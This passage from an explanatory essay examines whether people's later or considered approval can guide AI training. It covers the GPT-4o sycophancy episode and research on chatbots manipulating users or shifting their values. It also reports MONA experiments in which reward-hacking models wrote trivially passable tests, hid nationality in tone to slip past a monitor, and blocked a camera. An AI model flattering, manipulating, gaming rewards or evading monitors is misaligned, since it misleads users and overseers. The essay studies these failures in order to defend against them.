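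Success with a simulator also doesn't guarantee success with people. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trained a recommendation system using a learned model of how users respond. In a ten-round test, the system earned more reward than an off-the-shelf language model or a system trained by imitation. But the simulated user assigned that reward, so the test shows only that the system learned to score well with the simulator. Whether it would please real users depends on how well the simulator predicts their responses, especially to the recommendations the system has learned to favor.

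### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a ChatGPT update that users had seemed to like in tests. It finished releasing the update, a new version of the GPT-4o model, on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

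The update had added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, a small number of users tried the model and responded favorably. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went by the users' responses, a decision it later called wrong.

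The trial probably missed the problem because it relied on the same kind of feedback as the training. If users give more thumbs-up ratings to agreeable answers, a sycophantic model will score well in training and then pass the trial before release. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

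The episode is better evidence for that diagnosis than for the remedy of collecting ratings in hindsight. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and described its explanation as an early assessment. Neither account includes ratings from people who had acted on the model's advice and seen the results, so it is unknown whether hindsight ratings would have revealed the problem. OpenAI noticed it within days, partly through feedback from a much larger number of users.

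### Conversations that weaken people's judgment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with the chatbot Claude that could weaken users' own judgment. Some could give users false beliefs, as when Claude agreed that someone was the target of a conspiracy. In others, users left moral judgments to Claude, or had it make personal decisions and write personal messages for them. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025.

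Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. When there were signs that harm had actually occurred, ratings were well below average if users had acted against their own values or made moral judgments that weren't really theirs, but still above average if users had adopted false beliefs.

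People's later comments help explain the difference. Some had sent Claude's messages to partners or relatives and regretted it at once, writing things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". People who had come to believe in conspiracies mostly kept believing in them, and some had lost money or ended relationships because of those beliefs.

Hindsight seems to correct a rating when the result makes the mistake obvious, as when someone messages an ex-partner and gets blocked. It doesn't help when people interpret the result through the same false belief that led to it. Someone who loses friends over an imaginary conspiracy may conclude that the friends were part of it, and thank the chatbot for the warning. Asking this person for a new rating after six months could reward the chatbot for the harm it did.

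Ratings after regretted actions were low partly by definition, because the researchers often identified those cases by users' expressions of regret. They also saw each conversation separately, so they missed anyone who regretted something later and never told Claude. And they could not know how the same users would have rated more cautious answers.

A reward model doesn't necessarily reproduce the users' preference. Sharma and colleagues tested one trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, using 360 invented prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over the user's judgment. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers didn't much change how often the chosen answer did this.

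*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared sycophantic models with less agreeable ones. People rated the sycophantic models higher on quality and trust and were more likely to say they would use them again. But talking to one about a conflict made people less willing to repair it, perhaps partly because these models were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

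### Asking real people later

Since RLHS, researchers have begun to collect delayed ratings from people using chatbots in their own lives. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot's answer immediately and again when they open an email on a similar subject. Eight people used it for two weeks and gave 71 pairs of ratings, with an average of 44 hours between the two ratings in a pair.

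| Quality | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 |

Only the fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and it would not be after a standard correction for testing five qualities. With eight participants, a few disappointed people could account for much of the pattern. The direction still agrees with RLHS, in which early ratings were too favorable.

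The interviews show what changed people's minds. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then learned it was no longer in force. Another raised a rating after reading several papers on the topic. Both had checked facts, which often takes only a day or two. Learning how a decision feels to live with takes longer, and most of the conversations were about homework. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that an email on a related subject is weak evidence that the user has acted on the advice. They collected the ratings but didn't train a model on them.

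Longer studies can detect harms that a rating of a single answer would miss. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI model, or to no AI. Those with a model discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. Over time, the sycophantic model made interacting with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying. Users may not connect this change to the model, so their later ratings of it could miss the harm. To detect it, researchers would have to ask users about their interactions with other people.

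In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose using such delayed outcomes in training. They want AI companies to offer at least one optional mode that aims at long-term well-being instead of immediate approval. They cite a trial by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice but were no better off for it. In the most direct version of the proposal, people would compare whole conversations by their outcomes, such as how much regret they led to. This requires following people for weeks, and when someone regrets a decision, it can be hard to tell which of many answers contributed to it.

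Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-up questions can intrude on privacy and that the answers may be biased. They also accept that choosing which outcomes count as well-being can be paternalistic, so they want users to be able to refuse the mode or override its advice. That works for one person using a chatbot, but a town can build only one roof, and a resident who dislikes the planner's goal can't switch it off just for herself.

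A version that needs fewer resources would train a model to predict how things will turn out from part of a conversation, and use the prediction as an early reward. The model could learn from thousands of completed cases about jobs, purchases or breakups, but there are no completed cases for the roof.

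## Whether later approval shows that an outcome was good

Forecasting researchers treat what people say after living with an outcome as the right answer, and any earlier forecast that differs from it as an error. This makes sense if living with the outcome mainly teaches people what it is like, but less sense if it changes what they want. Suppose the town builds the roof and approval rises from 45% after five years to 90% after forty, when most residents have grown up under it and some find rain disgusting. The January survey found 65% approval, but it was not obviously 25 points too low, because the people who answered it wanted different things from a town than the residents forty years later.

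Sebo and Paul (2021) point out in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* that transformative experiences make planning harder for groups as well as individuals.

### Being glad afterwards

In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Harman asks why it sometimes seems sensible to choose something because you'll be glad you did, and sometimes seems a mistake. One evening she was deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a movie. She realized that if she worked she would be glad of it the next day, and concluded that she should work, which seems sensible. A fourteen-year-old who is considering having a child can likewise predict that she will love the child and won't wish she had waited, but Harman thinks she should wait anyway.

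Harman argues that the young mother can reasonably prefer the world that has her child in it, even if she fully understands that her life would have gone better if she had waited. She has a reason for this preference after the birth that she doesn't have before it, because she can't yet love a child who doesn't exist. Harman therefore rejects the explanation that love will distort the mother's judgment.

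Harman argues against a principle she calls *Reflection for Desires*. Under this principle, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you won't be in a worse position to judge by then, you should have that preference now. The corresponding principle for beliefs is more plausible, because beliefs are supposed to be true and the truth about a given matter doesn't change over time. But what it is reasonable for people to want can change when they come to love someone or when their character changes.

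Her most disputed example concerns parents deciding whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant. If they decide against it, they can expect to love the deaf adult their child becomes and not to wish for a different person. The adult will probably feel the same way. Harman considers these attitudes reasonable, but denies that they give the parents a reason to refuse the implant now. She believes that being deaf is worse than being able to hear, a view many deaf people reject, but her objection to the parents' reasoning doesn't depend on that belief.

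In another of Harman's examples, which is more like the roof example, someone who likes being lazy and challenging authority considers joining the army reserves. They expect the army to make them tough and respectful, and they expect to value those traits once they have them. Harman thinks this is no reason to enlist.

Comparing how strongly people would approve doesn't solve the problem either. Harman imagines a mother of four who can barely support her family and knows that a fifth child would leave them all considerably worse off. She will be intensely glad if she has the child, because she will love it, but only mildly glad to have been prudent if she doesn't. A system that maximized the strength of her later approval would recommend having the fifth child.

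Harman still thinks the reasoning is usually good. She will be glad she worked on the paper because working on it really is better than seeing the movie. Gladness is poor evidence when it comes from misleading information, attachment to someone, or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. A driver's approval of the car-free center is evidence that it was a good idea if she is glad because the streets turned out quieter than she expected, but it is much weaker evidence if she is glad because she met her husband in the new square.

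The philosopher Richard Pettigrew goes further in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), calling this kind of reasoning "always deeply mistaken" because it makes the wrong comparison. Someone who reasons this way considers whether they will prefer A to B after choosing A. Pettigrew thinks they should compare how much they would value A after choosing A with how much they would value B after choosing B.

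He illustrates the difference with two menus. On the first, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then you get the sorbet. On the second, you take a pill that makes you hate sorbet and hate ice cream slightly less, and then you get the ice cream. After the first menu you would wish you had ice cream, and after the second you would be glad you didn't have sorbet. But the first menu is plainly better, because you get a dessert you love.

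The wording of a survey therefore matters. Residents could say they are glad the town built the roof because they have come to dread weather, even if they enjoy life less than they would have in an open town. Asking how much they value their lives is closer to Pettigrew's comparison. But the town would also need to know how residents would have answered if it hadn't built the roof, and it would have to assume that both groups use the scale in the same way.

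Some appeals to future attitudes are legitimate. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, holds that future reasons sometimes have authority over present decisions. For instance, someone saving for retirement at thirty seems right to consider what she will want at seventy, even if she doesn't care about it yet.

### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe *adaptive preferences*, which people adjust, usually without noticing, to fit what they can get. Elster distinguished adapting from learning. If someone who has lived in both the city and the country has learned that she prefers the city, she should still prefer it after moving back to the country. If she prefers whichever place she lives in, she has probably just adapted.

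The idea complicates the findings on immune neglect. If people discover real advantages after a loss, the forecasters who overlooked them overestimated how bad the loss would be. If people have only stopped wanting what they can't have, the forecasters mispredicted their later mood but may have been right about the loss.

People's reports can differ greatly from their circumstances. The economist Amartya Sen cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which almost half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did. He thinks the widows reported poor health less often because deprivation had led them to expect little, not because they were healthier.

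The town could apply Elster's distinction to the roof by sending some residents to live in an open town for a year and seeing whether they still preferred the roof. If they did, their preference would look more like learning. The test can't be conclusive, though, because a year may be too short to come to like living with weather, and the residents who volunteer may be those who already miss it.

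### What disabled people report

Many disabled people report being about as satisfied with their lives as other people, although outsiders expect them to be miserable. The dialysis patients described earlier, for example, were in nearly as good a mood as healthy people. Patients may know something that outsiders don't, or they may have lowered their standards.

The case for patients' knowledge starts with focalism, the tendency to focus on one part of a situation and overlook the rest. A healthy person who imagines dialysis pictures the machine, but patients know how much of the week is left and what they can still do with it. Reynolds, in *Against Intuitive Horribleness*, connects the debate with epistemic injustice, which includes unfairly discounting what people say about their own experience. Calling a satisfied person's preference adaptive can also beg the question, because without independent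 evidence that their life is worse, the only ground for dismissing their report is the outsider's belief that it must be.

People judge their lives partly against what they expect, so patients who rate their lives highly may have lowered their standards. A patient may call a week good because it was good by the standards of someone on dialysis. The dialysis patients also expected to feel better if they were healthy, so they didn't regard the illness as harmless. The transplant patients who later recalled their old life as worse than they had rated it may have lowered their standards while they were ill, or they may have misremembered.

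The dialysis evidence supports trusting what patients say about their mood. They were rating how they felt, which leaves less room for adjusted expectations than judging their whole lives would. But people could also adjust how they use a mood scale, and feeling well doesn't show that nothing important has been lost. Someone who can no longer travel may be as cheerful as before and still have lost something she had good reason to want. The balance between patients' knowledge and adjusted expectations will also differ between conditions, since chronic pain continues to hurt in a way that deafness doesn't.

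Harman raises a possibility that both interpretations leave out. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has criticized the view that a deaf person's preference for her own life is a case of sour grapes. Harman agrees that the preference may not be misguided, because people can reasonably value traits that have made them who they are. But she thinks they could reasonably value such traits even if their lives would have been better without them. If so, a satisfied resident of the roofed town may be making no mistake, but her satisfaction still wouldn't show that the town was right to build the roof.

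### Policies people would endorse either way

Governments face this problem when they use *nudges*, which steer people's choices without removing any options. A common nudge is to enroll employees in a pension plan automatically and let them opt out. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". *'Better Off, As Judged by Themselves'* (Sunstein, 2017) argues that this standard is straightforward to apply when people already know what they want. For example, a man with heart disease who keeps forgetting his medicine is glad when his doctor sends him reminders.

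Judging an outcome by later approval is harder when the nudge creates the preference. In one of Sunstein's examples, Mary is automatically enrolled in a cheap health plan with limited coverage, likes it, and doesn't want to switch. She would have liked an expensive plan with better coverage just as much if she had been enrolled in that instead. Her later approval rules out any plan she would dislike, but it doesn't show which of these two is better for her. Sunstein suggests investigating that question directly, or looking at what well-informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. He also recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother, as a warning about counting manufactured approval.

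In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) consider this question for transformative experiences, where people might be happy with whichever option they choose. They think measures of welfare could sometimes show which choice is better, although it may be impossible to compare such different lives on one scale.

The town could get the same result. Suppose that after living with either the roof or a car-free center, 80% of residents would prefer the one they had. Whichever the town builds, a survey will seem to confirm that it chose well. Even a system that predicts both surveys perfectly has no basis for choosing between the two.

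*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) shows that requiring approval both before and after a decision isn't enough to solve the problem. It uses the example of two imaginary people who are deciding whether to adopt a child. The numbers are how much each person values life with and without an adopted child.

| | Life without a child | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before adopting | 12 | 8 |
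| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before adopting | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

If either of them stays childless, their values don't change. The unhappy parent prefers adoption both before and after adopting, so a nudge toward it would pass the test. But this person would value their life at 12 if they adopted and at 120 if they stayed childless. Asking people which option they prefer doesn't reveal this difference, even if they are asked at several points in time.

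### Weighing earlier and later selves

Pettigrew's solution treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and the self who decides as acting for all of them. The value of an outcome is a weighted average of how much each self values it:

value of an outcome = Σ weight of each self × that self's value for the outcome

Suppose the present self counts for three quarters and the future self for one quarter. Adoption is then worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38 to the happy parent, more than the 12 for staying childless. For the unhappy parent it is worth ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, less than the 120 for staying childless. So the happy parent should adopt and the unhappy one shouldn't.

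The second result is convincing, but the first shows how much influence a very satisfied future self can have, since the happy parent should adopt whenever that self's weight is above 1/30. With these numbers, Pettigrew's test permits a government to nudge this person into parenthood, even though he begins by saying that it seems wrong to do so and then rely on their changed values for approval.

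A system could exploit this by producing future selves who are extremely satisfied. Pettigrew's book allows people to give less weight to a self whose values are far from their own, which offers some protection. One of his characters, Fernando, wants to commit 10% of his pension to charity, but knows he will want to leave it to his children by the time he retires. The more strongly the older Fernando objects, the further his values are from the younger Fernando's and the less they count. Whether this removes the incentive to change people depends on how quickly the weight falls. If doubling a future self's satisfaction halves its weight, the system gains nothing, but if the weight falls by only a tenth, the system gains a lot.

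Someone therefore has to set the weights. Pettigrew thinks that people's statements and past choices provide some evidence of the weights they use, but he accepts that many people have never settled on any. The town has a further difficulty, because many of the people who will judge the roof in forty years haven't been born yet, so they aren't later versions of today's residents.

### Succeeding by changing people

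A planner that maximizes later approval can build something residents will like, but it can also change what they like. For example, it might fill the schools with lessons on the dangers of weather so that residents come to approve of the roof. It could also pay the roof's critics to move away, which raises approval without changing anyone's mind.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this incentive mathematically. In their model, an AI system's actions can change the person who evaluates them. For example, a system can show a user named Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, and rates the first exposure at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further exposure at +100. The total after three steps is

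−100 + 100 + 100 = +100

A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. A system that counts only his final judgment will convert him even if it plans just one step ahead, because it doesn't count his original objection.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
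|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Favors making people easier to please |
| Final | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | The person at the start | Can prevent people from changing their minds, or make them miserable |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the system | Can't help people develop better than that, and may still influence them badly |
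| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, if the system doesn't alter their development | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | Makes the system less capable and can still favor clickbait |
| Privileged | One judge selected as correct | Someone has to select the judge |
| Unambiguous desirability | Everyone the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

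The initial objective corresponds to stated approval, the final one to later approval, and the privileged one to considered approval. Carroll and colleagues think RLHF, as usually applied to language models, resembles the final objective, because people rate answers after reading them and the model can get higher ratings by swaying the rater.

Relying on the initial judgment is also risky. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then rate each further day at −10.

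The last objective in the table, their own proposal, allows the system to influence people only if every version of them, before and after the influence, considers the result at least as good as the system doing nothing. This protects Bob, but it would also rule out much that people come to value. For example, the driver who would learn to love the car-free center objects to it now, so her present self would veto it.

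Carroll and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a system that maximizes total ratings over a long enough period will always change the person's values, provided the changed person gives higher average ratings than the original ever would. Their proof covers a simple case with two sets of values and an irreversible change. In hindsight training, waiting longer gives people more information about the consequences, but it also gives a system more time to benefit from having changed those people.

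There is experimental evidence that training can produce this kind of influence. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. The chatbots learned to manipulate susceptible users, even when only 2% of users were susceptible, and behaved normally with most others. The experiment supports only part of the worry about the planner, because the users were simulated and the chatbots were winning good ratings rather than reshaping anyone's values over years.

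We can't identify bad influence from the mathematics alone. Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers in Bob's case could also describe influence that seems desirable. If the system were getting Bob to exercise, he might hate the first session and love the rest, and many people would say the system had helped him. To distinguish the two cases, someone has to judge which changes in a person are legitimate.

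### Asking a better-informed self

Considered approval is meant to show whether an outcome was good. In the best-known version of the ideal adviser, from the philosopher Peter Railton (1986), the adviser is a person's own fully informed self. Railton describes a traveler named Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. His better-informed self would want him to want clear fluids.

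The adviser considers what to want for Lonnie as he actually is. A fully informed person doesn't need a guidebook, for example, but would still want Lonnie to buy one. To apply this to the roof, a system would have to predict what each resident's fully informed self would want for the actual resident, who has limited knowledge and dislikes shoveling snow.

Lonnie's adviser needs only a fact about digestion, but someone advising on whole ways of life also needs to know what each of them is like to live. David Sobel (1994) doubted that one person could know this about every life available to them. Some lives depend on ignorance of the others. For example, nobody who has tried the alternatives can experience life as a person does who grew up in an Amish community without knowing what else the world offers. If the adviser tried the lives one after another, each would affect how the adviser experienced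 the next. The adviser could avoid this by forgetting each life before starting another and recovering all the memories at the end, but it is unclear why the adviser's reaction to them at that moment should be authoritative.

Connie Rosati (1995) argued that the problem also concerns personality. The traits a person needs to appreciate one life from the inside may prevent them from appreciating another. An adviser who could appreciate every life the person could lead might be so unlike them that they would have no special reason to follow the advice.

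Both objections apply to the roof. An adviser would have to know what the town is like both for someone who has never felt rain and for someone who has loved snow since childhood. The order in which she experienced the two lives could also affect her judgment. She might find the weather exhilarating if she had lived under the roof first, or the roof stifling if she had lived in the open town first.

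A defender of ideal advisers can reply that the town doesn't need anyone to compare every possible life. People often give useful advice with much less experience, and knowing more about the three projects should improve a judgment even if nobody can know everything. This seems right for Lonnie's milk and the roof's heating bill. The reply is less reassuring for the weather, because learning more about it may change the person who is judging.

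A person may also have no settled preference for an adviser to discover. Thaler and Sunstein's standard relies on "purified" preferences, the ones a person would have after correcting errors in their thinking. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that this is inconsistent with the finding in behavioral economics that people don't have a stable ranking of their options. If Mary likes whichever health plan she gets, correcting her mistakes may not reveal which one she prefers.

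### Extrapolating everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, extended the idea from one person to all of humanity. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The AI would also take into account how people would have developed together, since people change their views when they talk to each other.

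Yudkowsky begins with a simple case in which Fred can open one of two boxes and asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so someone who wants to help Fred will give him box B. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to correct much deeper mistakes in the same way, including mistakes about values, but to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. He suggested that a strong, clear objection from 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused preference held by 60%.

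This would make a planner cautious about the roof. If, on reflection, some residents would love a controlled climate and others would see it as a terrible loss, their wishes conflict, and the planner should leave the decision to them. It would act only if nearly everyone would reach the same conclusion on reflection. The proposal doesn't specify how much agreement is enough, or which ways of changing people's minds count as reflection.

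Carroll and colleagues classify Yudkowsky's proposal as a privileged objective, and show that selecting the right judge doesn't remove the problem of influence. Even if the would-be poet's original self is the correct judge, serving that self would still turn him into someone who hates the result. They also note that the states of mind people aspire to may be unreachable. If so, no actual person will ever be able to say whether the system predicted them correctly.

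### Which predictions anyone could check

These targets ask a system to predict different things, and some are easier to check than others.

| Target | What the system predicts | What observation can check |
|---|---|---|
| Later approval | What residents will say after living with each project | The answer for the project the town builds |
| Pettigrew's weighted value | How much each self values each project | The values of selves who come to exist, but not whether the weights are right |
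| Ideal adviser | What a resident's fully informed self would want for her | Nothing directly |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Where everyone's improved wishes would agree | Nothing directly |

Researchers could test small steps toward considered approval by having the system predict how residents' views of the roof will change after they read an engineering report, or after they spend a weekend in discussion with people who disagree with them. They could then compare the predictions with the residents' answers. Success would show that the system can predict how some information and discussion change people's minds. It wouldn't show that the system can predict the result of unlimited reflection, because people's views may change in different ways later in the process.

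Varying the order of the arguments would make such a test more informative. One group could hear the case for the roof first and the case against it a week later, and a second group could hear them in the reverse order. If both groups ended up with similar views, considered approval would at least be stable enough to predict. There might be no single answer to predict if the groups still disagreed after months of discussion.

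## Approving steps instead of distant outcomes

Predicting how people would judge a whole future after unlimited reflection is hard, and nobody can check the answer. Christiano's approval-directed agents predict only what an overseer would think of the next action. In an Arbital essay, he groups them with systems that do what the user would tell them to do and systems that learn what the user wants done in the short term, and calls them all *act-based agents*. An act-based planner for the town would estimate whether the council would approve of commissioning an engineering study this week, rather than how residents will judge the roof in forty years.

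### Why rough knowledge may be enough

Christiano argues that a system needs only the vaguest understanding of people to predict that a user won't approve of being killed. He thinks a great many interpretations of human preferences close to the right one are good enough. A system with any of these interpretations will ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, which should eventually correct its remaining errors.

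Approval is therefore easy to predict for "stop and ask". According to Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, it is also easy to predict for switching off when the user insists, even if the system estimates that it would be more useful running.

Christiano also expects mistakes to be milder when overseers approve steps. He argues in his original Arbital essay that an overseer who rates actions carelessly gets an agent that works carelessly, which people soon notice, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem. He suggests that when the stakes are high, overseers should sometimes make the agent consult them even if it already knows the answer, so that it also consults them when it wrongly thinks it does.

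The comments on the act-based essay include two objections. One comes from Yudkowsky, who, Christiano reports, expects a system to learn that people approve of whatever maximizes some notion of utility, get that notion slightly wrong, and kill its users because doing so maximizes the mistaken version. Christiano replies that this would be a comically bad prediction of what people approve of, so a capable predictor should notice the error or at least be unsure.

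Ryan Carey's objection is harder to answer. He accepts that actions resembling human ones may be safe, but expects a system that searches for the highest-rated action to find strange exceptions. Suppose asking the council deserves an approval rating of 0.8, and the system predicts this exactly. Every other action deserves 0.5, but the system's predictions for these actions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 100 other actions, there is about a 13% chance that at least one appears better than asking. With 1,000, the chance is 74%. In either case, the system then acts when it should have asked. Penalizing uncertainty would help, since the prediction for asking is the most certain.

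### How much forecasting is left

In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano argues that judging actions takes much less reflection than judging futures. Suppose a system has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer only needs to know which box is more likely to contain it given everything the system knows, not which box actually does. Judging a future that spans billions of years might require people to become much wiser than anyone is now.

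This lowers the standard the overseer has to meet, but it doesn't correct errors in the evidence. A council that takes the January survey at face value will approve of starting construction, and the residents' 20-point error will carry over into its rating.

Rating actions lets the council account for its own uncertainty, provided it uses a suitable scale. Christiano describes an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing. The agent believes that its overseer knows whether the bridge is safe. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent crosses. If the overseer gives −1,000 to driving onto a bridge that collapses, the expected rating falls to about −9, so it doesn't cross. A council that thinks the survey could be far off can likewise refuse to sign the contract for the roof and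 approve a cheaper step first.

### Where approved steps can lead

A series of approved steps can lead to an outcome nobody wanted, even if everyone predicts their own reactions perfectly. Suppose the town has three groups of equal size.

| Group | Ranking from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Shopkeepers | Covered center, covered main street, open town, full roof |
| People living beside the center | Covered main street, open town, full roof, covered center |
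| People on the outskirts | Open town, full roof, covered center, covered main street |

The shopkeepers want their customers to stay dry but don't want to pay for a full roof. The people beside the center dread a roof that ends at their door and drops its snow there. Those on the outskirts would prefer no roof, but if they have to pay for one, they want it to reach them.

First, the shopkeepers and the people beside the center vote to build a roof over the main street. Then the shopkeepers and the people on the outskirts vote to extend it over the whole center. Finally, the people on the outskirts and the people beside the center vote to extend it over the whole town. Each step wins two thirds of the vote, yet all three groups prefer the original open town to the fully roofed one.

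A planner that predicted each vote perfectly would build the roof. The town could avoid this by putting the open town on every ballot, because every group would choose it over the full roof. It could also return to the open town afterwards if removing the roof were cheap. Or the voters could look further ahead, since the shopkeepers and the people beside the center would reject the first canopy if they knew it led to the full roof, but they would then have to forecast the outcome again.

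Comparing each step with the starting point doesn't help if people's tastes change along the way. Suppose a resident accepts any roof extension that covers up to a tenth more of the town than she is used to. If she gets used to each one, ten extensions can cover the whole town with her approval, and by then she may no longer want it open.

### Short-sighted training and far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a training method in which the overseer looks ahead but the system does not. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The two kinds of training give an action different scores:

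ordinary score = reward now + expected later rewards

MONA score = reward now + overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a high reward at the end reinforces the early actions that led to it, even if nobody understands why they worked. This can teach a system *multi-step reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward through an unwanted strategy of two or more steps. With MONA, an early action is rewarded for its later effects only if the overseer can see how it will help. Training therefore doesn't reward the system for setting up a trick that succeeds later.

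Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which was scored by those tests. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct tests that almost any program would pass. Its programs scored well on those tests but did badly on better tests it hadn't seen. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs. A planner that writes a survey and then proposes projects to be scored by it would have the same opportunity to cheat.

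The second task was to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide on each loan from the rewritten version. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. The model with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described the same finances favorably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality missed this. The MONA model scored about as high as a model could without using nationality.

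The third task was a simple grid game where an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees the box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original project's published data for a neural network playing this game. With ordinary training, the network blocked the camera and scored twice 91.5% of the time. With MONA, it never did this, and it played as intended 99.9% of the time.

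These experiments are good evidence that the method removes this kind of incentive when one exists. They don't show how often such incentives arise, because Farquhar and colleagues designed each task to contain one. The researchers also told the programming model to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it.

### The limits of the overseer's foresight

A system trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognize in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder and people understood how good it was only after the game, so an overseer would probably have rated it badly. Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, when developers could usually detect and fix cheating.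 They developed it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

The overseer's foresight also limits how well the system does on ordinary tasks. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval in the grid game, the agent had to plan more steps ahead to do well, which made it more likely to block the camera. If the council wrongly expects residents to love the roof, it will approve steps toward it, and MONA will train the planner to take those steps.

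In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried letting the overseer see the outcome before giving approval, and the cheating returned. They had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the result to rate the rewritten application, so the system learned to write in a tone that swayed the copy.

This finding conflicts with Liang and colleagues' case for hindsight ratings. Hindsight ratings correct a rater's factual errors, but they also reward a system for any influence it has on the result, including influence the rater doesn't notice. Farquhar and colleagues expect foresight to be safer for future superhuman systems when combined with other methods for catching deception within a single step. In the roof example, foresight relies on an overseer who may be wrong by 20 points, while hindsight gives the planner a reason to shape how residents come to feel.

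The overseer can also get help with the forecast, for instance from a research team or a prediction market, where traders bet on what will happen. But traders bet only on the result, regardless of whether it comes about honestly. If they expected the planner to pay the roof's critics to leave, they would predict high approval later, and an overseer who relied on the market would approve the first step of the scheme.

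### Keeping feedback separate from action

MONA leaves a system with an incentive to mislead its overseer about the action it is taking now. Some actions could also change the recorded rating directly. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) proposed an earlier remedy. The system picks two actions independently, carries out one, and asks for a rating of the other. Training uses the rating only to adjust how often the system chooses the rated action.

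Suppose an honest action deserves a rating of 0.8, and tampering deserves 0.2 but adds 1 to whatever rating is recorded at that moment. With ordinary feedback, tampering is recorded as 1.2 and the honest action as 0.8, so the system learns to tamper. Now suppose the system separately picks one action to take and one to have rated, choosing each option half the time. Tampering then adds 1 to half of each option's ratings, so the honest action averages 1.3 and tampering 0.7, and the honest action keeps its lead of 0.6.

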